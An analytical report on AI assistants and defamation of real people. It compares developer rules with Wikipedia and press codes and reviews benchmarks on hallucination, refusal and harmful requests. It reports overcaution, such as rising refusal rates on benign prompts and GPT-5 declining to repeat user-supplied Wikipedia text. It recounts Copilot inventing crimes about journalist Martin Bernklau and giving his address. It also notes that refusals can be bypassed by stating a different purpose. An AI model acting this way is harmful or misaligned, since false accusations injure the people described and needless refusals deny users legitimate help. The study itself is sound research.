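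*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), which covers the company's general-access models, asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour might cause Anthropic, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight. Claude should be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else, and if it would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should help with one about Anthropic. Anyone can test this by changing the company's name in a request and comparing the answers.

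### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

The constitution relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. It asks Claude to weigh privacy against other values, including access to information and creative expression, and Anthropic doesn't rank them. The standard of honesty is strict, but it applies only to sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude makes in its own voice. A persuasive essay or satirical sketch that a user requested therefore isn't a lie. The standard doesn't cover whether a particular sketch is fair to its target, or what happens when somebody posts it without the request that shows it was meant as satire.

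In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises the constitution for underplaying its effect on individuals. He points out that Anthropic addresses it primarily to Claude, while OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for human readers. The audience matters to someone an assistant has accused of a crime, because they need to be able to look up a rule and show that the assistant broke it, which is harder with a list of values to balance.

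The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps have been more concrete. A 2024 prompt told Claude that if a user asked about a very obscure person, it should end its answer with a reminder that it might hallucinate. A person counted as very obscure if the information was unlikely to appear on the internet more than once or twice. Kalai and colleagues' later formula uses a similar quantity, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. The weakness of the rule was that readers would see an accusation before the reminder that it might be wrong.

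Prompts from 2025 told Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures, and persuasive writing that attributes invented quotations to them. The rule on quotations is sound, because a made-up quotation can be copied out of an essay and passed off as real. The rule on creative writing is too broad if taken literally, since it would prevent an ordinary political sketch about a president. Both rules also mention only public figures, although private people have at least as much to lose from an invented quotation.

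### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have published less about how their assistants should describe people, and much of it consists of terms for users. Google's generative AI policy prohibits harassment and deceptive impersonation but may allow exceptions for educational or artistic work. Under its guidelines for the Gemini app, the assistant should avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. The guideline doesn't list reputation, although a false report of fraud could damage an accountant's finances.

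Meta's licence terms for the Llama models prohibit users from generating defamatory content. In 2024 Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a model that screens other models' output, with a category for defamation that covers answers that are both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because a filter can't determine from the sentence "A court convicted her of fraud" alone whether it is true. In practice the filter has to look up the facts, or it will block true reports along with false ones. Meta acknowledged that the category may require up-to-date factual knowledge and recommended more complex systems where defamation is a serious concern.

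xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing prompts for its assistant Grok in 2025. One from July of that year told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and another told it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The second instruction is notable because an earlier prompt had shielded Musk from criticism. "Well substantiated" is a reasonable standard for claims about people, but neither instruction explains what counts as substantiation or separates private people from public ones.

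### Wikipedia's policy on living persons

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance for writing model specs. But there is plenty of guidance for humans on writing about living people, and Wikipedia's covers the work closest to an assistant's. Its policy on biographies of living persons followed a 2005 scandal over an anonymous editor's false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had once been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed online for about four months.

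The central rule is that editors must immediately remove contentious material about a living person that is unsourced or poorly sourced, without waiting for a discussion, and anyone who wants to restore it has to show that it belongs. The rule applies to flattering claims as well as damaging ones. For claims about a person, editors may not rely on anyone else's blog or social media posts, even if the author is an expert. They also may not use court records as the only support for such claims.

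For public figures, an allegation belongs in the article if several reliable publications have reported it, even if the person would prefer it removed. The policy's example is a politician who denies an affair that major newspapers have reported. The article should say that the affair was alleged, not that it happened, and include the denial. For people who aren't public figures, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime unless a court has convicted them.

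The policy therefore stops a senator from having a well-documented scandal deleted, while keeping a private person's arrest from becoming the main thing people find about them online. Its line between public figures and private people is vague, and editors argue over it at length on public discussion pages. An assistant has to draw the same line alone and within seconds, without anyone reviewing the result.

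Wikipedia also deals with critics. An editor who is in a significant dispute with someone should not edit that person's biography.

### Press codes

Journalists' codes are written for reporters who can make enquiries before publishing. In its code, the Society of Professional Journalists, an American organisation, tells reporters to seek out the people they write about diligently, so that those people can respond to allegations of wrongdoing. It recognises that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than those who seek power or attention. It also tells reporters to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any they can't avoid.

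In Britain, the Editors' Code, which the regulator IPSO enforces, requires newspapers to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. They must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and offer a fair opportunity to reply to them when reasonably called for. They must also justify intrusions into private life, and the public interest can be a justification.

Under the German Press Code, a suspect is presumed innocent until a court convicts them. A newspaper may still call someone the perpetrator before a verdict if they have confessed and there is evidence against them, or if they committed the act in public view. If a newspaper has reported a conviction that was still open to appeal, it should also report a later acquittal, unless that would go against the person's legitimate interests.

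Some codes are enforced more strictly than others. The American one is voluntary, and the German Press Council's strongest sanction is a public reprimand. Even so, a newspaper's readers know who published the story and where to complain.

### Which rules an assistant can follow

Assistants can easily follow the presumption of innocence, because it is mostly a matter of wording. An assistant can write "prosecutors charged her" where the source says so, and if it has a search engine, it can look up the outcome before mentioning the charge. It is arguably better placed than a newspaper to follow the German rule on acquittals, because it can check for later events each time it writes an answer, while a newspaper has to remember to write a second story.

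An assistant can only partly follow the practice of giving people an opportunity to reply. It can't telephone the accountant, but it can look for a published denial and report it next to the allegation. If it finds none, it should be careful how it says so. News stories often end by noting that the subject didn't respond to a request for comment, and a model trained on thousands of them may repeat the phrase when nobody made a request. That would be false and would make the person look evasive.

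Wikipedia's burden of proof works well for answers based on retrieved documents. It is harder to apply to answers from memory, which have no source in Wikipedia's sense. Applied strictly, the policy would forbid an assistant without web access to mention any crime by a living person, even a conviction that was major news for months. That is too strict, since models are fairly reliable on facts that their training text repeats constantly. Under a looser rule, an assistant would look up any serious accusation before making it, and would make one from memory only if the case is very widely known. The model would still have to judge how widely known a case is, and it gets this wrong when it mistakes an unfamiliar name for a familiar one.

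Wikipedia also forbids editors to combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Applied generally, this rule would make an assistant much less useful, because people use assistants to put information together, but it is worth keeping for accusations. When an assistant confuses two people with the same name, it has usually combined sources in this way, linking a crime described on one page to a person described on another by inference alone.

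It is harder to say whether assistants should follow the ban on court records. The ban exists partly because volunteers can misread a record or attach it to the wrong person, and assistants can make the same mistakes. But a user about to hand their savings to someone may have a good reason to want that person's record. An assistant could tell the user where to find it and which details to compare to confirm it is about the right person, and leave out the accusation unless those details match.

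Journalism's rules on corrections hardly transfer to assistants. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but an assistant gives a false answer to particular users in private, and the company may not know which ones. If the company keeps chat histories, it could search them and notify those users, though this would intrude somewhat on their privacy. It can more easily correct future answers, but that doesn't inform an employer who has already read the false one.

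The rule about disputes doesn't fit assistants either. A Wikipedia editor with a grudge can leave the article to somebody else, but ChatGPT has no neutral colleague to take over a question about OpenAI's opponents. Refusing to discuss them would hide their criticism, to OpenAI's benefit. It would be better for the assistant to disclose that its maker is a party to the dispute, rely on outside reporting, and give the critic's case in terms the critic would accept.

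OpenAI referred to professional norms in 2026 without specifying whose norms apply. A reporter, a reference librarian and someone writing a job reference all describe real people, but they have different duties.

### The rules compared

The OpenAI column follows the 2025 text, with the later commitment on objectivity.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Wikipedia | Press codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
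| Serious accusation | Avoid errors and express uncertainty | Be honest in sincere assertions | Remove it unless well sourced | Check it, and correct errors |
| Charge without a conviction | General rules on truthfulness | General standard of honesty | Usually omit it for private people | Presume innocence |
| Private facts | Withhold them, even if online | Weigh privacy against other values | Leave out most personal details | Publish only with a justification |
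| Insults and satire | Avoid abuse unless explicitly asked | Requested satire isn't a lie; 2025 prompts avoid fiction about public figures | Keep a neutral tone | Separate comment from fact |
| The organisation's critics | No system messages that compromise objectivity in its own products | No special weight for the company's interests | Editors in a dispute stay away | Avoid or disclose conflicts |

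Suppose a user asks an assistant that follows the 2025 Model Spec whether Jana Holt, the accountant with a convicted namesake, can be trusted. Newspapers covered the namesake's trial, so the conviction probably isn't private, though a cautious model might call it sensitive and decline to discuss it. If the model does mention the conviction, it should cite an article and make clear that nothing connects the article to the accountant. It may also ask which Jana Holt the user means. OpenAI tells models not to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse, but this question is meant to identify the person. The rules thus allow a helpful answer, but they also leave room for a refusal that wouldn't help the user.

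Wikipedia's policy gives a firmer result. An editor who added the conviction to a text about the accountant would be combining sources about two different women, and anyone who noticed should delete the addition at once. The accountant probably wouldn't have an article at all, which protects her from being misdescribed there but leaves a reader who has a decision to make with no information.

An assistant can apply Wikipedia's standard to what it asserts about the accountant and the Model Spec's to what it tells the user about the search. It might answer, "Newspapers report that a court convicted a woman named Jana Holt of fraud. I found nothing that links her to the accountant you're asking about. Do you know the accountant's age or where she has worked?" If the user supplies an age and the reports give a very different one, the assistant can say that the convicted woman is almost certainly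 someone else, which would protect the accountant better than saying nothing about the conviction.

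## Tests of what models say from memory or write on request

Researchers can measure whether models follow rules like these, though not many have tried. Most tests of memory answers deal with factual accuracy in general and include people as one topic among many. Other tests look at what models write when a user asks for something damaging. (Errors that assistants make with documents in front of them call for different tests.)

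### Scoring a model that sometimes declines

A model answering from memory can be right, be wrong or abstain. Suppose Model A answers 100 questions about people and gets 60 right. Model B answers 50 of the same questions, gets 45 right and abstains on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 45 |
| False statements | 40 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 45% |
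| Errors among questions answered | 40% | 10% |

A leaderboard that counts right answers would rank A first, but A made 40 false statements about people and B made 5. Replacing A with B would give users 15 fewer right answers and subject the people described to 35 fewer false statements.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false statement does. If a right answer scores one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer −k, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 45 − 5k. They tie when k is 15/35, or about 0.43, so B scores higher even if a false statement does only half as much harm as a right answer does good. Under Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a confidence threshold of 0.9, k is 9, which gives B zero points and A −300.

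A model that declined every question would make no false statements, but it would be useless, so a good test must also report how often a model declines questions it should have been able to answer.

Graders must also agree on what counts as declining. The grading instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) count any specific guess as a hallucination, even if the model hedges and the guess is correct. That may be harsh for a guess at someone's first name, but it seems about right for accusations, because "I'm not sure, but she may have a fraud conviction" still gives the user a reason to avoid her.

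### Checking a biography claim by claim

Longer answers are harder to mark because one paragraph can contain twenty claims, most of them true. FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a generated biography into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored only about 58% at the time, even though everyone in the original sample had a Wikipedia page.

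*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later applied a version of the same method to 13 models, using 250 prompts on Wikipedia topics of all kinds. One model extracted the claims from each answer, a search found the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a model judged whether those passages supported it. The passages supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims, the highest share for any model, and 38% of Mistral Nemo's. An unsupported claim may still be true, because Wikipedia may not mention it, but Wikipedia covers these topics well.

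A model could raise its score by writing one safe sentence and stopping. To prevent this, Bang and colleagues also count the supported claims in an answer, up to 32, and combine the two measures. This makes sense for a question about the effects of a cyclone, but a short answer about a private person may be the best one available, and it would score badly.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses unfair omissions. A biography that mentions a charge but leaves out the acquittal gets full credit for the charge. Splitting sentences into claims could also remove attribution, so that "a former client alleges that she stole money" is checked as "she stole money."

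### Short questions about well-known subjects

Questions with one right answer are easier to mark. OpenAI's PersonQA consists of short questions about public figures, and its results drew attention because newer models did worse. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) gives the hallucination rates OpenAI published in 2025: 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. A model may have a higher rate because it attempts more questions, as Model A does, rather than because it knows less. OpenAI said at the time that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong.

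Those rates are out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* dates from September 2026, and we can learn little about a model released so much later from a figure for o3. According to *GPT 5.5*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, OpenAI also tested that model for hallucinations on a different kind of sample, real conversations that users had flagged. This is closer to everyday use, but it probably misses the errors that matter most here, because a user who has never met the accountant has no reason to flag a made-up conviction.

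HalluLens also has a short-question test. For each run, a model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, so that developers can't train on the answers. The pages come in equal numbers from ten bands of prominence. An automated judge decides whether the tested model declined to answer and, if it didn't, whether the answer was right. The judge agreed with the researchers' own checks about 96% of the time.

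| Model | Declined | Wrong, of questions answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% |

GPT-4o and the largest Llama are real counterparts of Models A and B. GPT-4o answered about 43 of every 100 questions wrong, and Llama about 12. Llama becomes the better choice once a false statement does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude 3 Sonnet declined as often as Llama, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so a model that declines often isn't necessarily declining the right questions.

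The models in this test date from 2024, and newer models may do much better. The effect of obscurity will probably last longer. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors on less prominent subjects. Llama 405B's error rate stayed fairly level, and the Llama models tended to decline more often on the most obscure questions, which is roughly what an assistant should do when asked about someone it has barely read about.

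Bang and colleagues define hallucination relative to a model's training data and treat factual accuracy separately. Under this definition, a disputed statement isn't a hallucination if something in the training data supports it. So a model doesn't hallucinate when it repeats an accusation that a newspaper has since withdrawn, even though it says something false about a person. A low hallucination rate therefore gives little reassurance about contested claims.

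### Invented names

Testers often can't find out which of a model's claims about an obscure subject are true. An invented name avoids this problem, since any specific detail about it must be false. Bang and colleagues made up animals, plants, medicines, businesses and brands, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and checked whether models would describe them.

Jung and Gonen did the same on a larger scale with PhantomBench. They cut up real terms and titles, recombined the pieces into 62,411 new ones, and threw out any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their hallucination rate is the share of replies that don't abstain. They tested six widely used open models on the whole set, and the average rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. The models with the lowest rates also tended to decline more questions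 about real things, so their low rates came partly from a general reluctance to answer.

The newest models in the study, which took smaller samples, were Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated invented events, works and places as real in 29% to 36% of its replies, depending on the question. When asked directly whether such a thing existed, GPT-OSS on its lowest reasoning setting wrongly said yes only 5% of the time, but when asked where it was or took place, it gave an answer 80% of the time. Larger models didn't always do better. On the location question, the rate for Alibaba's Qwen 3 rose from 16% with 14 billion parameters to 43% with 32 billion.

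PhantomBench does not include people. Invented people would be harder to test because a plausible personal name probably belongs to somebody. The results may still be relevant to real people who seldom appear in print. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, models' abstention rate on invented things correlated strongly with their rate on rare real things (0.76) and much less with their rate on common ones (0.32).

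Abstentions can contain falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them closely and found that 36% went on to make specific claims about something related. In 17% of the 64, those claims were wrong or made up. A similar reply about a person might be "I know nothing about Jana Holt, but there is a Johanna Holt who lost her licence." Other replies decline to give a detail but accept the question's premise. If a user asks how long the accountant's sentence was, "I don't know the length of her sentence" would count as an abstention, but it implies that she was sentenced.

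### The Apertus test on private people

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models, in October 2026. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how their safety team tested the models by hand before the release for a list of risks that included defaming a private person. In this test, a user who means no harm wants information about a real person and receives something partly false and prejudicial.

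The team tried two scenarios. In the first, a two-stage prompt led up to a lawsuit that never took place, to test whether the model would treat it as real. In the second, the team looked for biographies that included enough correct detail to identify a private person but got other facts about that person's life wrong. The second scenario is well chosen because correct details, such as a person's town and employer, make it clear that the biography is about a real person, whereas a wholly invented one may describe nobody. Readers who recognise those details also have more reason to believe the rest.

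The languages were English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Serbian, in Cyrillic script, represented languages with little training text, and it has a notable number of speakers in Switzerland. Results varied widely by language and by the name of the person. In the vast majority of cases, the models declined to write about the person. When they did write, they either added disclaimers or produced text that nobody could reasonably have connected with a real person. They refused to write about the imaginary lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian.

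Xu and colleagues accept that the models could improve on this, but they decided not to block the release because the models did better than other commonly used open ones. That comparison helps developers choose between open models. But a Serbian speaker in Zurich can't learn from it how often the model will make up a lawsuit about them, and Xu and colleagues give no counts.

The models were also less cautious in Serbian on topics other than defamation. They reliably warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages but not in Serbian, and they refused less often in Serbian in the team's weapons tests. Caution that a model learns mainly from English examples may not carry over well to other languages. If so, a developer who tests only in English will overestimate how well the model protects people whom users discuss in other languages.

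Even when it reports counts, a manual test can't show that a failure is rare enough. Suppose a model invents a lawsuit in one answer out of every thousand. A tester who tries 100 names has less than a 10% chance of seeing this happen, but the model would do it about a thousand times in a million such answers. Anyone can also download Apertus and run their own copy, which weakens Volokh's proposed remedy, a filter that a company adds after it receives notice. The developers can send updates to people who registered for the download, but they can't install them on other people's copies.

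Xu and colleagues also used the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that mostly sound riskier than they are. The smaller model refused 4% of them after the first stage of fine-tuning and 82% by the time of release. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 3% to 68%. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. A model that refuses so much more often than it did before may be declining questions about private people out of general caution, in which case it would probably also decline to tell a client whether an accountant is on a public register.

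### Asking for an accusation

An assistant can also harm someone by doing what a user asks, but requests that involve accusations vary widely. A user who wants a smear asks for claims the user knows are false, such as made-up evidence that a rival embezzled money. An honest reviewer describes a bad meal that nobody else can verify. A whistleblower discloses real wrongdoing, often by someone more powerful. A satirist exaggerates in ways the audience should recognise. Many users give their own account of someone who isn't there, such as a landlord or a former partner, and the account may be true, one-sided, or both.

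Only the smear calls for a flat refusal, and research has concentrated on requests of that kind. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 80,539 harmful texts from 23 models, of which 3,994, or about 5%, fall under harassment, defamation and impersonation. The paper studies what models produce when their safeguards fail, so it doesn't report how often the safeguards hold or how the models treat legitimate requests. Only nine of the 23 models were tested on every subcategory, so the evidence on defamation may come from fewer than 23 models.

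Every model produced harmful text in all 15 broad categories. Ma and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by averaging an automated grade with the share of comparisons in which a judge found the model's text worse than another model's. The strongest models scored about 0.70 overall, and a weaker one scored 0.40. More capable models tended to cover a wider range of harmful topics (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation between capability and harmfulness was weaker and could be due to chance.

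In examples of harassment, one model made up realistic personal details, while another was openly hostile. The made-up details are more dangerous to the person's reputation, because readers may well believe a false story that includes a date and a workplace but are unlikely to mistake a string of insults for a report of something that happened. An overall harmfulness score may not show this difference.

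Whether models refuse to write personal attacks depends heavily on how the user presents the request. In *DeflectBench* (2026), models refused almost every direct request for a personal attack on a named, fictional opponent in a debate. They refused almost no requests that stated a different purpose, although they labelled nearly everything they wrote as an example of a bad argument. Refusal rates varied little by debate topic, ranging from 19% to 30% across 80 claims. A personal attack need not contain a false statement of fact, so this isn't a test of defamation. The results do suggest that models respond strongly to the stated purpose, even though a malicious user can make one up and an honest user may not think to mention theirs.

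### Whether models recognise a legitimate request

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers a much better range of requests. Its 1,000 fictional conversations come from 300 scenarios, 30 of which concern defamation. Those 30 include a harsh restaurant review based on a genuine experience, a disclosure of corporate misconduct, and satire about invented politicians. They also include a flyer that accuses a school-board candidate of embezzlement, a witness statement turned into a fundraising page about an abusive former partner, and a correction for a newsletter that named the wrong burglary suspect. Reasonable editors might disagree about almost all of them.

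But Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could recognize broken rules, not whether it would write these texts. They gave it a finished conversation and a written policy, and asked it to list every rule the chatbot had broken, which is the job of a guardrail, a system that checks an assistant's output. When the rules were independent of one another, GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set in 54% of cases. This fell to 35% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and to 13% when the policy also used unfamiliar concepts. The standard is strict because a typical conversation broke five or six rules and a single mistake counts as failure. The figures also cover all ten domains, from fraud to privacy, and there is no human score to compare them with.

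Still, the drop is a bad sign for rules about accusations, which have many exceptions, such as the German Press Code's exception for a suspect who has confessed. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as if the chatbot had endorsed it. A guardrail with this fault could block "the court found no evidence that she stole" because it resembles "she stole". It could also block a contested claim even when the assistant attributes it to someone else.

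Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 declined to judge 7.9% of conversations. This refusal rate doesn't measure how often an assistant would turn away an honest reviewer or a whistleblower.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) provides some evidence of needless refusal. Researchers asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5 in particular objected to "specific, recent claims about real people and events that I can't verify", and some refusals cited a risk of defamation. The user had supplied the text, and OpenAI's rule on transforming such text suggests that the model should have helped. The researchers caution that these explanations reflect wording learned in training, so the stated reason may not be the real cause.

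A better test would use pairs of requests that differ in one respect. In one version, a user who fell ill after a meal asks for help writing a review of the restaurant. In the other, the user asking owns the restaurant across the street and has never eaten at the one being reviewed. The test would report both how often a model helps the competitor write a smear and how often it refuses to help the real customer.

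Graders would need more options than "complied" and "refused" to give credit for careful help. For example, when a user wants help with an angry account of a former partner, an assistant might include only what the user saw and ask where they plan to send or post it. A statement for the police and a public fundraising page need different treatment, even if the wording is identical.

### An invented crime and a wrong birth date

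Most tests of memory answers use subjects with Wikipedia pages, because a grader needs something to check the answers against. This excludes the people models know least about. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) began with 500 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and dropped anyone whose page had fewer than 20 sentences, which left 324 people in English. Someone like the accountant would not have been on the list, and good results for famous people don't show how a model will describe her.

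For a similar reason, these tests largely don't measure whether models confuse people who share a name. A question about MacArthur has one intended subject and one right answer. If a model asked which Jana Holt the user meant, its reply would probably count as a refusal in a test that expects a short factual answer.

Few tests take account of how much an error harms the person. Abdaljalil and colleagues had GPT-4 insert mistakes into true biographical sentences, then had people sort the mistakes by form. An entity error swaps one name or place for another, a relation error changes how things are connected, and a sentence-level error contradicts the evidence more broadly. Their examples include a man who founds the wrong political party and a companion of Muhammad who wins the Nobel Prize for Physics. These categories are useful for studying how models go wrong, but they have little to do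 with how much harm an error does. Giving a seventh-century man a Nobel Prize departs further from the facts than changing "testified against the fraudster" to "testified as the fraudster", but only the second error could damage someone's reputation.

Counting all errors equally can make the more harmful of two models look safer. Suppose Model A makes 40 false statements, all of them wrong birth dates, while Model B gets four birth dates wrong and invents one conviction. If an invented conviction does 100 times as much harm as a wrong birth date, B's errors add up to 104 units of harm and A's to 40, even though B made far fewer errors.

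Nobody knows whether 100 is the right weight, but developers can make their tests more informative without an exact one. They could report invented crimes and professional misconduct separately from other errors, along with the number of questions asked and the languages used, and let readers decide how much more an invented conviction should count than a wrong birthday.

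## Tests of answers built from web sources

An assistant that searches the web may be less likely to invent a criminal conviction, but it can still attribute a real one to the wrong person.

### From a question to a cited sentence

To answer from web sources, an AI system first turns the user's question into a search query. If it turns "Can I trust Jana Holt, the accountant?" into a search for "Jana Holt", it drops the detail that distinguishes her from her convicted namesake. The search may then return pages about several people with that name. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* describes its writer's own searches for people on Perplexity, an AI search service, which mixed up the biographies of people with the same name.

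Next the system picks out passages, since whole pages are often too long to use. An accurate passage can leave out something the reader needs. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, found this with the short previews Google shows under its search results. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the previews gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events in the company's history. A passage about a fraud charge can mislead similarly if the acquittal appears further down the page or in a later article.

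The model then writes the answer, and it can drop the words that marked a claim as somebody's opinion. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected examples in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Microsoft's Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO from an interview as fact. When a Canadian broadcaster asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity named five of his children without a source, although the broadcaster's evaluator knew only of rumour and speculation about them. An answer can also be out of date even if its source is current. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope and cited a page that correctly reported his death and Leo XIV's succession.

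Finally, the system attaches citations, which may not support the sentences they follow. ChatGPT wrote that a reporter at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, had described Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, as weakening the independence of the judiciary. The cited article doesn't discuss judicial independence. The answer also misrepresents the reporter by attributing to them an accusation that isn't in the article.

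### Martin Bernklau and the crimes he reported

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials in Tübingen for decades, typed his name and town into Copilot to see how his articles were doing online. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot answered that a 54-year-old man of that name had been charged with abusing children and had confessed in court. It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. These were descriptions of defendants in cases Bernklau had covered. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number, and directions to his home.

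Bernklau recalls further answers in a German television report, which the video translation company alugha has transcribed. One described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot confirmed it and called it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. Another answer gave his age as 54, so a system that compared its own answers could have noticed that it was describing more than one man.

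It isn't clear which step failed. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), computing lecturer Simon Thorne attributes the error to training, because Bernklau's name had appeared so often near words about abuse and fraud. But Copilot also used search results, and the model may have misread the pages it fetched. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page. Heise online points out that lawyers and judges could face the same problem.

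After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for about three days and then came back. Microsoft later set up an automatic reply that described the error and said that Bernklau was innocent. When The Decoder tried Copilot after the story broke, the answer was correct, but its citations included videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because no human had written the accusations. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Bernklau's legal action initially failed.

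Even the corrected answer can harm Bernklau, because someone who asks about his cultural journalism may now learn that a chatbot once called him a child abuser.

### Experiments with shared names

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 questions about names that could refer to more than one person or thing. In its main example, one document gives Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963, which is right for the basketball player. Another gives 1956, which is right for a professor of the same name. A third gives 1998, which is wrong for both. A good answer gives 1963 and 1956, explains which man each year belongs to, and leaves out 1998.

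Each question came with between five and six documents on average, nearly four of which supported a correct answer. To make false documents, the researchers took real pages and replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They also added irrelevant pages. A reply counted as correct only if it contained every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

| Model | No documents | All documents together | Documents read separately |
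|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The last column is the researchers' own method, in which separate copies of a model each read one document and answer from it alone. Another copy compares the answers and explains which ones are well supported, and the first copies may then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. This is meant to keep a single page about the professor from being overlooked among several about the basketball player. The method helped more when models faced only one kind of problem. With shared names but no planted falsehoods, GPT-4o-mini improved from 51.5% to 63%.

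Extra pages about one of two people made the standard methods up to 8% worse, even though every page was true and relevant. The models tended to favour the answer supported by more pages and drop the other. This puts Jana Holt at a disadvantage, because newspapers cover fraud trials but seldom cover accountants who have done nothing wrong. False pages did far more damage, and with up to three of them, the standard methods' performance fell by 46%.

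Wang and colleagues suggest that including a falsehood can be worse than leaving out a correct answer, which is easy to accept when the falsehood is an accusation. Their test is still easier than the accountant's case, because every correct answer had at least one document to support it. The web may contain no page about the accountant, in which case everything the model reads about "Jana Holt" concerns the other woman.

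### How likely is it that the accountant is the convicted woman?

Suppose 40 women, including the accountant, are named Jana Holt, and a court has convicted one of them of fraud. If each is equally likely to be that woman, accusing the accountant based on her name alone has a 97.5% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose that the trial reports mention the convicted woman's home region. The accountant comes from there, and so do 1 in 20 of the other women. On average 39/20, or 1.95, of the others match, so the accountant's chance is 1/(1 + 1.95), about 34%. A second detail, such as a year of birth, might also fit the accountant and 1 in 20 of the others. If it is independent of the first, the expected number of other matches falls to 39/400, or about 0.1, and her chance rises to about 91%. In general,

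P = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × qᵏ)

where n is the number of people with the name, q is the share of the others who match any one detail, and k is the number of independent details that match.

At 91%, the accusation against the accountant would still be false about one time in 11. Under the rule V > p × H, with invented values of V = 50 and H = 1,000 for a fraud conviction, an assistant can make the accusation only if the chance of error is below 5%. A third independent match would raise the chance that the accusation is true to 99.5%, which satisfies the rule.

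Details are often less independent than they look. A woman's home town and her employer's town are usually close together, so the second match adds little to the first. If half of the women who share the first detail also share the second, the accountant's chance is about 51% after both matches, not 91%.

Equal starting odds may also be wrong. Someone who commits fraud often needs access to other people's money, so an accountant is a more likely culprit than a nurse. But a woman recently convicted of fraud may be in prison or barred from the profession, so an accountant who is practising today is a less likely culprit. The distance between the court and the accountant's town also lowers the odds. The user may be asking because of a rumour, which could be based on real evidence or on the same confusion of names. The table shows the chance that the accountant is the convicted woman under three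 starting assumptions.

| What matches | A third as likely as each namesake | Equally likely | Three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.8% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| One detail | 15% | 34% | 61% |
| Two details | 77% | 91% | 97% |
| Three details | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Under all three assumptions, the accusation is probably false with a name match alone and probably true with three independent matches. The choice of starting odds matters most between these cases, where an assistant would have to defend its choice. An assistant also mustn't count the same fact twice, so if her occupation has already raised the starting odds, it can't count again as a matching detail.

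A reliable mismatch, such as a 25-year age difference, is much stronger evidence than a match, and no number of other similarities should outweigh it. Asking the user for the accountant's age may therefore be more useful than searching again.

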